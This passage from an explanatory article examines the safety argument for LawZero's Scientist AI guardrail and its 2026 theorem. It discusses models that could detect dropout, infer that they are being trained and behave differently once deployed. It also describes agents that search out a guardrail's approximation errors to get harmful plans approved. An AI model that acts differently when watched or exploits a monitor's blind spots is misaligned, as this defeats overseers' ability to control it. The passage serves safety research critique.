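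Bengio, Richardson and colleagues don't assume independence in the theorem. They acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises. They argue that the loss must give real weight to questions about safety, so a broad blind spot would move a Predictor into a higher-loss band. That helps only if the questions cover the blind spot. Moreover, R is the largest share in any band, including high-loss bands.

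The argument for a small C is that no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. This is plausible for a goal unrelated to accuracy, but less convincing for a blind spot, because ordinary training could favour a simple rule that happens to overlook some danger.

### Safe according to the posterior

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the data don't reveal a hazard, the posterior can miss it, and a Predictor that also misses it doesn't count as dangerous under this measure. The researchers exclude from their result harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by poor data or too little computation, as well as deliberate misuse, hostile questions and interactions between several Predictors.

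Even a perfect Predictor outputs an average over theories, which can hide a danger that only an improbable theory predicts. To cover such cases, the 2024 harm bounds used the highest estimate from a cautious set of theories, while the 2026 guardrail relies on the average.

More data may not reveal the danger, because the guardrail has to predict the effects of interventions, and observation alone can't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If Y is harmful and X causes it, a forecast that averages the two possibilities understates the risk of setting X, even though the forecast is honest in the paper's sense.

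### Whether a predictor can stay free of goals

Some researchers worry that training a very capable network could create a process inside it with its own goals, even if nothing rewards those goals. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The theorem counts a Predictor as dangerous based on its outputs, whatever produced them, so it doesn't need to detect such goals. Bengio's argument is therefore as strong as the case that R and C are small.

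The Explainer offers a second defence, because people can read the reasons it produces and the Predictor must assign them consistent probabilities. But a network might hold information that never appears in its explanations. Getting a model to report such information is an unsolved problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and the researchers say their design solves it only partly.

A 2026 study by LawZero researchers (Fornasiere et al.) found that language models can recognise dropout and random noise applied to their internal activity. Because engineers use dropout in training, the researchers discuss whether a model could infer from dropout that it is being trained. A network that behaved differently in training and in use could have a low loss and still be dangerous.

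Hatfield-Dodds raises a different problem, that only "a trivial for-loop" separates a tool from an agent. Someone could ask the Predictor which of 1,000 plans is most likely to make money, carry out that plan and repeat. The design accounts for this by placing any goals in code around the Predictor, where people can read them and the guardrail can check each action. However, the theorem doesn't cover the safety of the resulting agent.

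### Approximation errors and search

The accuracy argument implies that, with enough training, confident errors become rare among the questions the system normally receives. But as with the 2024 bounds, an agent can search for the errors of an approximate posterior. If the Predictor wrongly judges one in a million harmful plans to be safe, an agent that tries ten million harmful plans will find about ten that pass, even if it picks them at random.

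Bengio, Richardson and colleagues answer that more computation shrinks the errors, and that developers can set cautious thresholds and abstain when uncertainty is large. They also argue that approximation alone gives the Predictor no incentive to steer the world. Their reply covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not a separate agent that exploits its mistakes. This omission matters because one of the first planned uses of Scientist AI is as a guardrail around other companies' agents.

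### Cost and experiments so far

Critics also doubt that Scientist AI can arrive in time to matter, because the leading systems are improving quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025). The design also calls for training the Predictor from scratch, because an existing language model might already have learned to imitate human goals.

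*Safety from Honesty* argues that the Predictor doesn't have to be less capable than a language model trained with the same data and computation. The converted records contain all the original text plus its sources, so a good enough Predictor could in principle recover the probability of every next word. The researchers haven't tested whether current training methods achieve this.

A guardrail has to predict the effects of what the best agents do, though it might not have to match those agents at everything. Nobody can check an estimate of harm in the open world as easily as a short program can check a long proof.

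The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It cites, as an early implementation of training towards a posterior, a 2022 method by Deleu and colleagues that trains a network to propose causal graphs in proportion to their posterior probability. The network by Bellot and Dhir described earlier also approximates a posterior over causal models, but the tests described there had only two or three variables. The 2026 paper suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on converted text as a first comparison, although the paper's argument would not establish that this model is safe.
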